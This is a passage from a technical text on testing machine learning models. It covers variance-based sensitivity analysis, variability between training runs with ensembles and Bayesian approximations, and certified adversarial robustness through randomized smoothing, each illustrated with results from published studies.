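The variance decomposition assumes independent inputs. If x₁ and x₂ in the running example have a correlation of 0.5, the first-order index of each input for (x₁ + x₂)/√2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the two add up to 1.5. The total index of each falls to 0.25, because fixing one input leaves the other less room to vary. Since the total index is now below the first-order index, it can't be interpreted as the first-order effect plus interactions. An input can even have a nonzero first-order index when the model doesn't use it. If Y = x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁, then x₂ has a first-order index of 0.25.

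Shapley effects, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, always add up to 1. Imagine learning the inputs one after another, and credit each with the share of the variance that it explains beyond those already known. The Shapley effect of an input is its average credit over all possible orders. With two inputs, this is the average of the first-order and total indices:

Shᵢ = (Sᵢ + S_Tᵢ)/2.

For the correlated running example, this gives (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5 for each input. In Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent inputs, each also gets 0.5, since the two share the interaction equally. (The SHAP values common in machine learning use the same averaging to explain a single prediction, rather than the variance over many.)

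Shapley effects still give credit to correlated inputs that the model doesn't use. When Y = x₁, the correlated x₂ gets 0.125. That is reasonable if the engineer wants to know which measurements carry information about the output, but misleading if she wants to know which inputs the model uses. Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, so analysts sample random orders of the inputs. They also need a way to draw some inputs conditionally on the others.

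Another problem is that treating dependent inputs as independent can produce unrealistic samples. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) applies Sobol analysis to neural networks, and one of its data sets contains medical records on diabetes. One record is of a 32-year-old who has had eight pregnancies, and another is of a 21-year-old who has had one. Drawing each column independently could produce a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies, and the indices would then partly describe how the network responds to patients who are very rare. Three of the first five records give insulin as zero, presumably because nobody measured it, so an index for insulin could partly reflect whether a patient had the test.

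Any sensitivity index describes the model, not causes in the world. A network that predicts diabetes may respond strongly to blood glucose because high glucose is a sign of the disease, so a large index for glucose wouldn't show what causes diabetes. An input with a small index may still be a cause, because the network may get the same information from another column.

### Image classifiers

An image's pixels are strongly dependent, but a tester can transform the image and draw the sizes of the transformations independently. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, did this for two factory models. Polynomial chaos approximates the output by a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the input distribution, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances of its terms. Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ already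 has this form for standard normal inputs, so we could read its indices off directly.

The first model was a network with 11.7 million parameters that recognises defects in photographs of welds. Bahr and colleagues took one photograph and drew 1,000 combinations of brightness, rotation and tilt by Latin hypercube sampling. Brightness ranged from zero to twice the original, rotation up to 30° either way and tilt up to 20°. They fitted polynomials of up to fourth order to the log-odds of the predicted probability, and the relative error was about 6%. With three inputs, the fit needs only 35 coefficients.

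| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 37.0% |
| Brightness alone | 17.1% |
| Rotation alone | 11.0% |
| Brightness and tilt | 16.2% |
| Rotation and tilt | 9.6% |
| Brightness and rotation | 3.0% |
| All three together | 6.1% |

Adding up the rows that involve each input gives total indices of 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. In Bahr and colleagues' table, 0.03 is the index for the interaction between brightness and rotation, although their text gives it as the index for each of the two inputs. About 35% of the variance comes from interactions, which changing one input at a time would have missed.

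The second model checks that BMW's factories have fitted the right emblem to a car. Bahr and colleagues took 100 real photographs under a lamp, varying the brightness from 0 to 7,000 lux and using any angle of rotation. The interaction between brightness and rotation accounted for 40% of the variance, rotation alone for 37% and brightness alone for 23%. Some interaction was inevitable, because the angle can't make a difference in complete darkness. The relative error of the fit was 23%, so the order of the three figures is uncertain.

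These shares depend on the input ranges as much as on the networks. In a simple sum of two inputs with equal variances, doubling the range of one raises its share from 50% to 80%. A factory whose camera never tilts by more than 2° should repeat the weld analysis with that range before spending money to address tilt. Bahr and colleagues also leave open whether indices calculated from one image apply to others.

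An older use of Sobol indices is to find which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, divided each image into an 11 by 11 grid and darkened the 121 regions by random amounts. They treated those amounts as the inputs and estimated each region's total index with the two-matrix scheme. With N = 32, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image. They wanted the method to catch combinations of regions that masking one region at a time would miss. For example, a classifier may still recognize a face when one eye is hidden, but not when an eye and the mouth are both hidden.

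To test the explanations, Fel and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On one ImageNet network, their method scored 0.121 (lower is better), while masking one region at a time scored 0.350. RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks, scored 0.127 with about twice as many runs.

On film reviews, however, deleting one word at a time did better. For the language model BERT, it scored 0.531 (lower is better), while the better of two Sobol versions scored 0.598. Fel and colleagues attribute this to their masks, which removed half the words on average and therefore often destroyed the evidence the method was meant to find. When they removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527. So the distribution of the masks affected this comparison more than the choice between the two methods.

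### Language models

Newer studies divide the variance of a language model's results between the question, the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the response. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the wording of benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other edits that should leave the right answer the same. They scored each answer as right or wrong and divided the variance of the scores into two parts:

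Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | question]) + E[Var(Y | question)].

Dividing the first part by Var(Y) gives the first-order index of the question, and dividing the second by Var(Y) gives the total index of everything else. Romanou and colleagues attribute the second part to wording. It made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each prompt only once, so the second part also includes any variance between runs of the same prompt, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

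A large wording share doesn't mean that a model fails often. A model that answers every question correctly on 90% of wordings is wrong only 10% of the time, but its wording share is 100% because no question is harder than any other. The share is zero for a model that is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, even though it is wrong 50% of the time.

Running each prompt many times helps separate the effect of its wording from random variation between responses. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 responses to each version from every model. A program counted the ideas and scored their originality.

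| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Comparing two prompts by the number of ideas in a single response to each would mostly measure chance. The prompt's 36.4% share for originality also depends on which prompts Haase and colleagues chose. Five of the ten used deliberate strategies, such as asking the model to act as a creative person, and only four made minor changes, such as spelling errors. If all ten had made only minor changes, the prompt's share might well have been much smaller.

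The inputs in a sensitivity analysis can also be parts of the model. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) studied the 24 main components of the language model GPT-2 small, which has one attention and one feed-forward component in each of its 12 layers. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one on factual prompts. Then they either set a component's output to zero or replaced it with the same component's output on another prompt. As in the total index, they divided the average squared change in the preference by twice the preference's variance.

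Deletion sets a component's output to zero, which tests only one artificial value, whereas replacement draws from values the component actually produces. For the first feed-forward component, replacement gave an index 2.3 times as large as deletion. In one case, the model was completing a sentence about who owns Yahoo! Tech. When Guo and colleagues inserted the component's output from a sentence about the location of the Cologne Carnival, the right answer fell from first place to 95th. Their method ranked this component first of 24, while three standard measures of importance ranked it between 9th and 13th.

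Replacement doesn't make the components independent, because each layer works on the results of earlier ones. An index above 1 is impossible for independent inputs, so Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the replacement has created an unnatural combination. None of the factual-recall estimates exceeded 1, but dependence can also distort an index below 1.

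## Uncertainty in the trained model itself

Testers usually measure a failure probability on one trained model, but another training run would have produced a different model. A random seed typically sets a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The examples are also only one sample of those that could have been collected. Changing the seed or the examples changes the final weights, and therefore the failure probability.

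This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose training determines the threshold t in the running example, and t is normally distributed across training runs with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.3. A model with t = 4.8 fails with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷, and one with t = 4.2 fails 17 times as often. The average failure probability across training runs is 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice the probability for t = 4.5, because models with low thresholds cause most of the failures.

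*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models differing only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests. This happened with computer vision, medical imaging, language and health-record models.

### Separating the model from the inputs

Let θ stand for the trained model, P(θ) for its failure probability, and P̂ for the share of failures in n runs on fresh inputs. The law of total variance divides the variance of P̂ into two parts:

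Var(P̂) = E[Var(P̂ | θ)] + Var(E[P̂ | θ]) = E[P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]/n + Var(P(θ)).

The first part comes from the random choice of test inputs and the second from differences between models. They add, like the parts of the variance in the sensitivity analysis, because the error from the inputs averages zero for every model and so can't be correlated with the differences between models.

More test runs shrink only the first part. A million runs on one model can measure its failure probability very precisely, but they don't measure the failure probability of the next model trained.

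Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, use this law to study how misleading a single training run can be. They trained each kind of model 50 times on different random subsets of the data and scored its predictions on a fixed test set. The worst case was data on bicycle hire in Seoul, where a single model's error score typically differed from the average of the 50 by 94% and came within 10% of it only 6% of the time. These were small regression problems with at most 2,000 training examples, so the figures may not apply to large networks.

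### Retraining, the bootstrap and ensembles

The most direct way to sample models is to repeat the training with new seeds. This shows how much the result depends on randomness in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of training examples, because every model learns from the same ones.

The bootstrap imitates collecting a new data sample. From a training set of N examples, the tester draws N examples with replacement, trains a model on them, and repeats the process. Each resampled set contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them several times. The tester should set the validation data aside before resampling, because otherwise copies of the same example can end up in both the training and validation data. If the examples come in groups, such as patients from the same hospital, the tester should resample whole groups. The bootstrap can't show what a model would have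 learned from kinds of examples that the original data lack. Its models may also be slightly worse than the real one because they learn from fewer distinct examples.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different seeds. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that five networks are common and that the computation required grows in proportion to their number.

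An ensemble's failure probability usually differs from the average failure probability of its members. If three models each fail on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, their majority vote fails on 2.8%. A company that will install a single model therefore needs the failure rates of the individual members.

### Sampling from a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution p(θ) over the network's weights and update it with the training data D:

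p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

The posterior distribution over weights gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Drawing weights from it produces models that are plausible given one data set. Retraining instead shows which models the training procedure tends to produce. A procedure that always finds the same network has no spread between runs, even if many other networks are plausible given the data.

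For a large network nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples by repeating the step

θ ← θ − η∇U(θ) + √(2η) ε, where U(θ) = −ln p(D | θ) − ln p(θ).

Here η is a small step size and ε is standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards a better fit, and the noise keeps them moving among plausible values. This is the Langevin move from multilevel splitting, applied to weights instead of inputs. This version usually uses a gradient estimated from a small batch of data and omits the Metropolis-Hastings correction.

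Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. A Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of U, often for the last layer only. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through late in training.

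These three approximations describe the neighbourhood of one solution. Networks trained from different seeds often reach separate solutions, and the weights between them perform much worse. Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the main reason ensembles have usually outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in tests.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at every step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally the user turns it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

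1. Train one network with dropout.
2. Run it many times on the same input, dropping a new random set of units each time.
3. Use the average output as the prediction and the standard deviation of the outputs as its uncertainty.

This requires only one training run. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 runs per input and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this has a Bayesian justification. Applying dropout is the same as drawing weights from a family of distributions in which the connections from each unit are either all present at their learned values or all zero. They show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, fits this family to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. Averaging the runs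 in step 3 therefore gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the Bayesian prediction.

The argument shows that dropout is an approximation, but not that it is a close one. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model. On problems with an exact solution, they found that dropout gave zero probability to the true model, and that the multiple peaks in its predictions came from the design of the method. For example, in a model with a single weight, dropout allows that weight only two values, zero and one other. Any other true value therefore has probability zero, and the two peaks appear whatever the data.

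Another objection concerns the size of the uncertainty. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions cᵢ from the last layer's units, and dropout removes each unit with probability r and divides the remaining contributions by 1 − r to keep the average the same. The variance of the output is then

r/(1 − r) × Σ cᵢ².

With ten contributions of 0.5 and r = 0.15, the output is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.66. The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the distance between the input and the nearest example. They can affect the uncertainty only through the contributions, which aren't guaranteed to grow where data are missing.

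Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a small Bayesian network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. The uncertainty of both Bayesian models grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while that of dropout stayed almost constant. Combining dropout networks trained from several seeds did make the uncertainty grow in the gap, but it gives up the advantage of training only once. They used small networks and simple problems, and say more experiments would be needed to reject the method completely.

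### Tests on shifted data

Model uncertainty should matter more when the inputs differ from the training data, because the data constrain the models less. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, with networks that use brain and muscle signals to classify a rodent as awake, in dream sleep or in other sleep. They trained the networks on ordinary mice from one source, then tested them on other mice from that source and on five shifted data sets, which included mice with narcolepsy, recordings from other laboratories, and rats.

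The scores below are macro F1, with a maximum of 100. F1 combines the share of a state's cases that the network finds with the share of its answers for that state that are right, and macro F1 is the average over the three states. U-Sleep and CNN-GRU are two network designs.

| Method | U-Sleep, ordinary | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, ordinary | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
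| Laplace, last layer | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 90.8 | 77.4 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |

The ensemble did best on shifted data for both designs, though for CNN-GRU its lead over the best Bayesian methods was small. Combining ten SWAG models from different seeds raised the U-Sleep score only slightly further, to 82.5, so most of the gain came from combining separately trained models.

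Variation between seeds matters more to a tester. Sørensen and colleagues trained each single network five times and reported confidence intervals. The standard deviation between runs, calculated from those intervals, was about 0.2 points for CNN-GRU on ordinary mice and 2.6 on the shifted data. Runs that agree closely on familiar inputs can therefore disagree a lot on unfamiliar ones, so the outer sample of models has to be evaluated on the same input distribution as the final test.

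Sørensen and colleagues did not include dropout. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout with ensembles on CIFAR-10 photographs and on heavily corrupted versions of them. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Right, ordinary | Right, corrupted | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, corrupted |
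|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 3.4 | 32.3 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 3.2 | 30.8 |

On corrupted photographs, dropout and the ensemble were equally accurate within the margin of error. The ensemble's confidence was more realistic, but still off by about 21 points on average. BatchEnsemble saves computation by having its members share weights, with only a small modification for each. Its members were nearly identical, so it behaved like a single network.

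*Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* includes all three kinds of method. As the inputs moved away from the training data, uncertainty rose clearly for a neural ensemble and a Bayesian linear model, and less for dropout.

Ensembles don't always estimate uncertainty better than dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested models that predict how a car bumper deforms. If errors are normally distributed, the true value should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction about 95% of the time. It did so only 42% of the time with an ensemble of ten, compared with 100% for dropout, although the ensemble's predictions were more accurate. The spread of an ensemble measures how much its members disagree, so it misses any error they share.

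*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) found a similar pattern. Under strong shift, the correlation between uncertainty and actual error was 0.83 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.45 for dropout. Under mild shift, it was 0.04 for the ensemble and 0.42 for dropout, probably because the five networks had learned almost the same function. The ranking can also change with the amount of training data. On one data set of building energy use, *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that dropout was almost certainly better than ensembles with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200.

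Retraining is still the safest way to estimate how failure rates vary between models. Nobody would deploy a network with 15% of its units missing, and its failure rate may differ from that of every fully trained network.

### An outer loop over models and an inner loop over inputs

Nested sampling estimates both parts of the variance:

1. Train K models with new seeds, new data samples or both. This is the outer loop.
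2. Test each model on n fresh inputs and record its share of failures, P̂ₖ. This is the inner loop.
3. Calculate the variance of the K shares.
4. Subtract the average of P̂ₖ(1 − P̂ₖ)/(n − 1), the variance expected from the inputs alone.

Without step 4, the models look more different than they are. Suppose ten models have a mean failure rate of 1%, each tested on 1,000 inputs, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If every model had a true rate of exactly 1%, the observed rates would still have a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.31 points. Variances subtract, so the estimate of the true spread is

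√(0.4² − 0.31²) ≈ 0.25 percentage points.

The error is worse for some other quantities, such as the fraction of training runs that would produce a model with a failure rate above 1.5%. If the rates are normally distributed, that fraction is about 11% with a spread of 0.4 but about 2% with a spread of 0.25.

With only ten models, however, the estimate of 0.25 is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the variance of ten normal values runs from 0.47 to 3.33 times the observed variance. After subtracting the sampling variance, the true spread could be from zero to about 0.66 points. Ten models with identical failure rates would show a spread of 0.4 points or more about 10% of the time.

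If the estimate stayed at 0.25, ten times as many runs would narrow the interval to between 0.16 and 0.48 if they tested the same ten models on 10,000 inputs each, or to between 0.16 and 0.34 if they tested 100 models on 1,000 inputs each. The second option would require training 90 more models.

If the aim is only to estimate the average failure rate over models, the best number of inputs per model is

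n = √( (C/c) × (W/B) ),

where C is the cost of training a model, c is the cost of one test run, W is the average variance of one result within a model, and B is the variance between models. In the example, W/B is about 1,600. If training takes an hour and a test run takes a hundredth of a second, n is about 24,000.

Step 4 assumes that each model gets its own inputs. Giving every model the same inputs makes comparisons between them more precise, but the subtraction is then usually too large. In that case, the tester has to estimate the sampling part from how the models' results differ on each input.

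### A framework for biomarker classifiers

Chuah, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers*, examine a classifier's fitted parameters as well as its accuracy. Their framework is for classifiers that diagnose a condition from measurements such as the levels of substances in the blood. They demonstrated it on blood samples from 159 children, 83 of whom had an autism diagnosis, with 24 measurements per child.

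They first used a series of statistical tests to find 11 measurements that carried reliable information. They then built six classifiers, each with five measurements as inputs, and added two kinds of noise to the data. Replacement noise swaps a share of each measurement's values for random draws from a normal distribution with that measurement's mean and standard deviation. Gaussian noise adds a random error to every value. At each of ten noise levels above zero, they made 1,000 corrupted copies of the data, retrained each classifier on the same 70% of the children in every copy, and tested it on the rest.

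Accuracy fell by about four percentage points for every 10% of values replaced, reaching 50% when all were random. A classifier that starts at 94% would therefore stay above 80%, a common requirement for clinical use, until about a third of the values were wrong. Gaussian noise did less damage. These are the results when its standard deviation equalled that of the measurement itself:

| Classifier | Accuracy without noise | Mean accuracy with noise | Standard deviation with noise |
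|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 93.8% | 94.4% | 1.3 points |
| Support vector machine | 93.8% | 93.8% | 1.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 95.8% | 95.4% | 1.8 points |
| Neural network | 95.8% | 95.1% | 1.9 points |
| Partial least squares | 93.8% | 91.1% | 4.7 points |
| Random forest | 91.7% | 84.7% | 5.2 points |

It is surprising that such heavy noise cost four of the classifiers less than one point, and this deserves a check on new patients.

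Chuah and colleagues predicted that the random forest would be the least robust, because only two of its five inputs were among the 11 reliable ones. Its parameters for the other three also varied most under replacement noise. But they note that their forest had only 16 trees, which makes it sensitive to noise anyway. The support vector machine and partial least squares used the same five inputs, but only one of them was stable, so the choice of inputs can't explain the difference between them.

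Comparing a model's parameters across training runs can reveal instability that its accuracy doesn't show. If two measurements are closely related, a classifier may rely on one after one training run and on the other after the next, with the same accuracy. This comparison works poorly for neural networks, as Chuah and colleagues acknowledge, because a network's individual weights have no clear meaning.

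In this framework, each corrupted copy changes both the trained classifier and the test inputs, so the standard deviations in the table combine the variance from both. Testing each retrained classifier on many corrupted versions of the test data would separate the two sources.

The same problem affects another test, in which Chuah and colleagues randomly split the uncorrupted data into training and test sets 1,000 times. The random forest's accuracy ranged from 77% to 100%. They take this as more evidence against the forest, but each test set had only 48 children. A classifier that was always 92% accurate, the forest's average, would be expected to score 77% or less about once in 1,000 independent tests of that size. The range is therefore weak evidence that retraining changed the forest much.

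### When one model is enough

The outer loop is unnecessary when the question concerns one finished model whose weights won't change. The developers of a blood test for pancreatic cancer, in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, kept their classifier fixed and tested it on 100 perturbed data sets, with noise based on the measured repeatability of its seven biomarkers. It detected 92.7% of cancers on average, and between 89.6% and 96.0% in individual data sets. That is the right design for showing how measurement noise affects this classifier. (A language model can give different answers to one prompt even when its weights are fixed, but those variations belong in the inner loop.)

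A tester who wants to compare training methods or predict how a model will behave after its next retraining needs the outer loop. A company that retrains every month can avoid the loop by testing each new version before release.

A model chosen as the best of several needs a further test. If ten models all fail on exactly 1% of inputs and the company tests each on 1,000, the one that scores best will show a failure rate of about 0.55% on average. The company should run the chosen model on fresh inputs and report that result.

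## Robustness guarantees from random sampling

A model that rarely fails under random noise can still be vulnerable to an attacker, as the linear model with 784 features was. Random sampling can protect against attackers, but only by modifying the classifier. Randomized smoothing does this by running the original classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. To change that answer, an attacker must move the input by at least a distance that the operator can calculate.

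### The formula and why it holds

Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input x, and returns the class that f is most likely to give. Suppose f gives this class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

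R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and distance is ordinary straight-line distance. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f calls 97.7% of the noisy copies a 7 and σ is 1, then R is 2.

The proof for two classes starts from the fact that shifting an image by δ shifts its cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f classifies as a 7 can't change much.

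Among all classifiers f that call 97.7% of the original cloud a 7, the share falls furthest for the one whose wrong answers lie where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier that is wrong on everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

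For this classifier, only one normal variable matters. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the original image, and the shift brings the image closer to it by ‖δ‖/σ of them. The share of copies that f calls a 7 becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other f with the same p_A does at least as well.

In the earlier linear model, an attacker needed a step of length 2. With σ = 1, the model classifies a fraction Φ(2) of the noisy copies correctly, and the formula gives a radius of 2. With σ = 0.25, the fraction is Φ(8), and the radius is still 0.25 × 8 = 2. The formula gives the exact distance because a linear classifier is the worst case. For other classifiers the true distance may be larger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

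### The certification algorithm

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a one-sided 99.9% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

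The second step needs fresh copies for the same reason that a company should retest the best of ten models.

If all N copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/N), or about 1 − 6.9/N. (This is the 3/N rule for tests without failures, at 99.9% confidence instead of 95%.) The radius then depends on N as follows:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Upper bound on disagreement | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
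| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.000069 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000069 | 4.35σ |

Ten times as many runs add only about half of σ to the certified radius, because the tail of the normal distribution falls quickly. This limit applies even if f gives the same answer everywhere and the true radius is infinite. In the linear model with σ = 0.25, 100,000 runs can certify a radius of only 0.95, less than half the true distance. With σ = 1, the same number of runs would typically certify about 1.97.

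The algorithm also discards information by treating all the other classes as one. Suppose f gives the right class half the time and no other class more than 10% of the time. The full formula would give a radius of 0.64σ, but the algorithm abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests confidence intervals that use the counts of several classes and reports good results at both small and large radii.

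### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate is a worst-case guarantee that no shift shorter than R changes g's answer, whether the shift is random or chosen by an attacker. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues used in *PRBench* can find a failing input, but one may still exist when they find none.

Sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong certificate for a given image, so across 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

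The certificate applies only to g, so the operator has to use g instead of f, which may still change its answer after a tiny shift. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size.

The operator can't run g exactly in deployment either. Cohen and colleagues run f on, say, 100 noisy copies and return the winning class only if it clearly beats the runner-up. Otherwise the program abstains. If all 100 votes go to two classes, the winner needs at least 67. This limits the chance of returning a different answer from g's to at most 0.1%. However, an attacker can stay within the certified radius and still make the vote close enough that the program abstains. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time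 with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only method that had given such guarantees for full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues used a standard 50-layer network trained on noisy images. A ball of radius 1 around an image contains the images made by changing a single pixel from black to white, or by changing 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

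More recent systems first remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, and then run an ordinary classifier. The two networks together count as f, so the proof still applies. The denoiser's mistakes leave the image slightly altered, which can mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained it on the resulting images. They describe their certified accuracy as a new state of the art.

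| Radius | Certified, 2019 | Right without attack, 2019 | Certified, 2025 | Right without attack, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

Cohen and colleagues (2019) list σ = 0.5 for radius 2, which appears to be a mistake, because 100,000 noisy copies of an image can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. The 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 presumably comes from their σ = 1 classifier, which was right on 44% of images without an attack, compared with 57% for the σ = 0.5 classifier.

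Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their figures have standard errors of four to five percentage points. Their six-point lead over an earlier denoising method at radius 0.5 is therefore uncertain, but the improvement since 2019 is much too large to be chance. Some of that improvement comes from better networks rather than better smoothing, since the denoiser alone has 552 million parameters.

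The table also shows smoothing's main drawback, lower accuracy. A larger radius requires more noise, and more noise hides more of the image. With the 10,000 copies that Hedayatnia and colleagues used, σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.6, so the last two rows require σ = 1, and accuracy falls from 79% to 68%. Without smoothing, a larger classifier of the same general type is right on 88.6% of ImageNet images, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

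### Objections to smoothing

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor (*RRISE*, 2026). Cohen and colleagues argue that certification belongs in testing, and that a prediction using 100 noisy copies of an image takes only 0.15 seconds. But this still requires a hundred times the computation of running the model once, which is a lot for a service that answers millions of requests.

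Newer papers propose ways to speed up certification. *RRISE* proposes estimating the radius for each new input with a surrogate model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. A network is only approximately linear over the range of the noise, so whether such a certificate is sound depends on how the method accounts for the approximation error.

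A more fundamental objection is that normal noise protects only against changes whose total (Euclidean) length is small. If an attacker may change each of d numbers by up to ε, the total length can reach ε√d. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 numbers, so a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a third of one brightness level. Even a radius of 3 allows only two levels. Small rotations move an image much further than either radius.

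Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has k times as many pixels along each side, averaging each k-by-k block divides the noise by k, so σ can be k times larger. √d also grows by a factor of k, so the protection per pixel stays the same. This argument applies to extra resolution, but not to extra inputs that carry separate information, such as the columns of a medical record.

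Other noise distributions give guarantees against other sets of changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that an earlier method with uniform noise certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images against changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5. A certificate has to cover the same kind of change that the attack makes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates based on straight-line distance with attacks that limit the change to each feature separately. The classifier did better under attack than its certified accuracy suggested, but the paper rightly calls this a consistency check rather than proof that the certificate covers those attacks.

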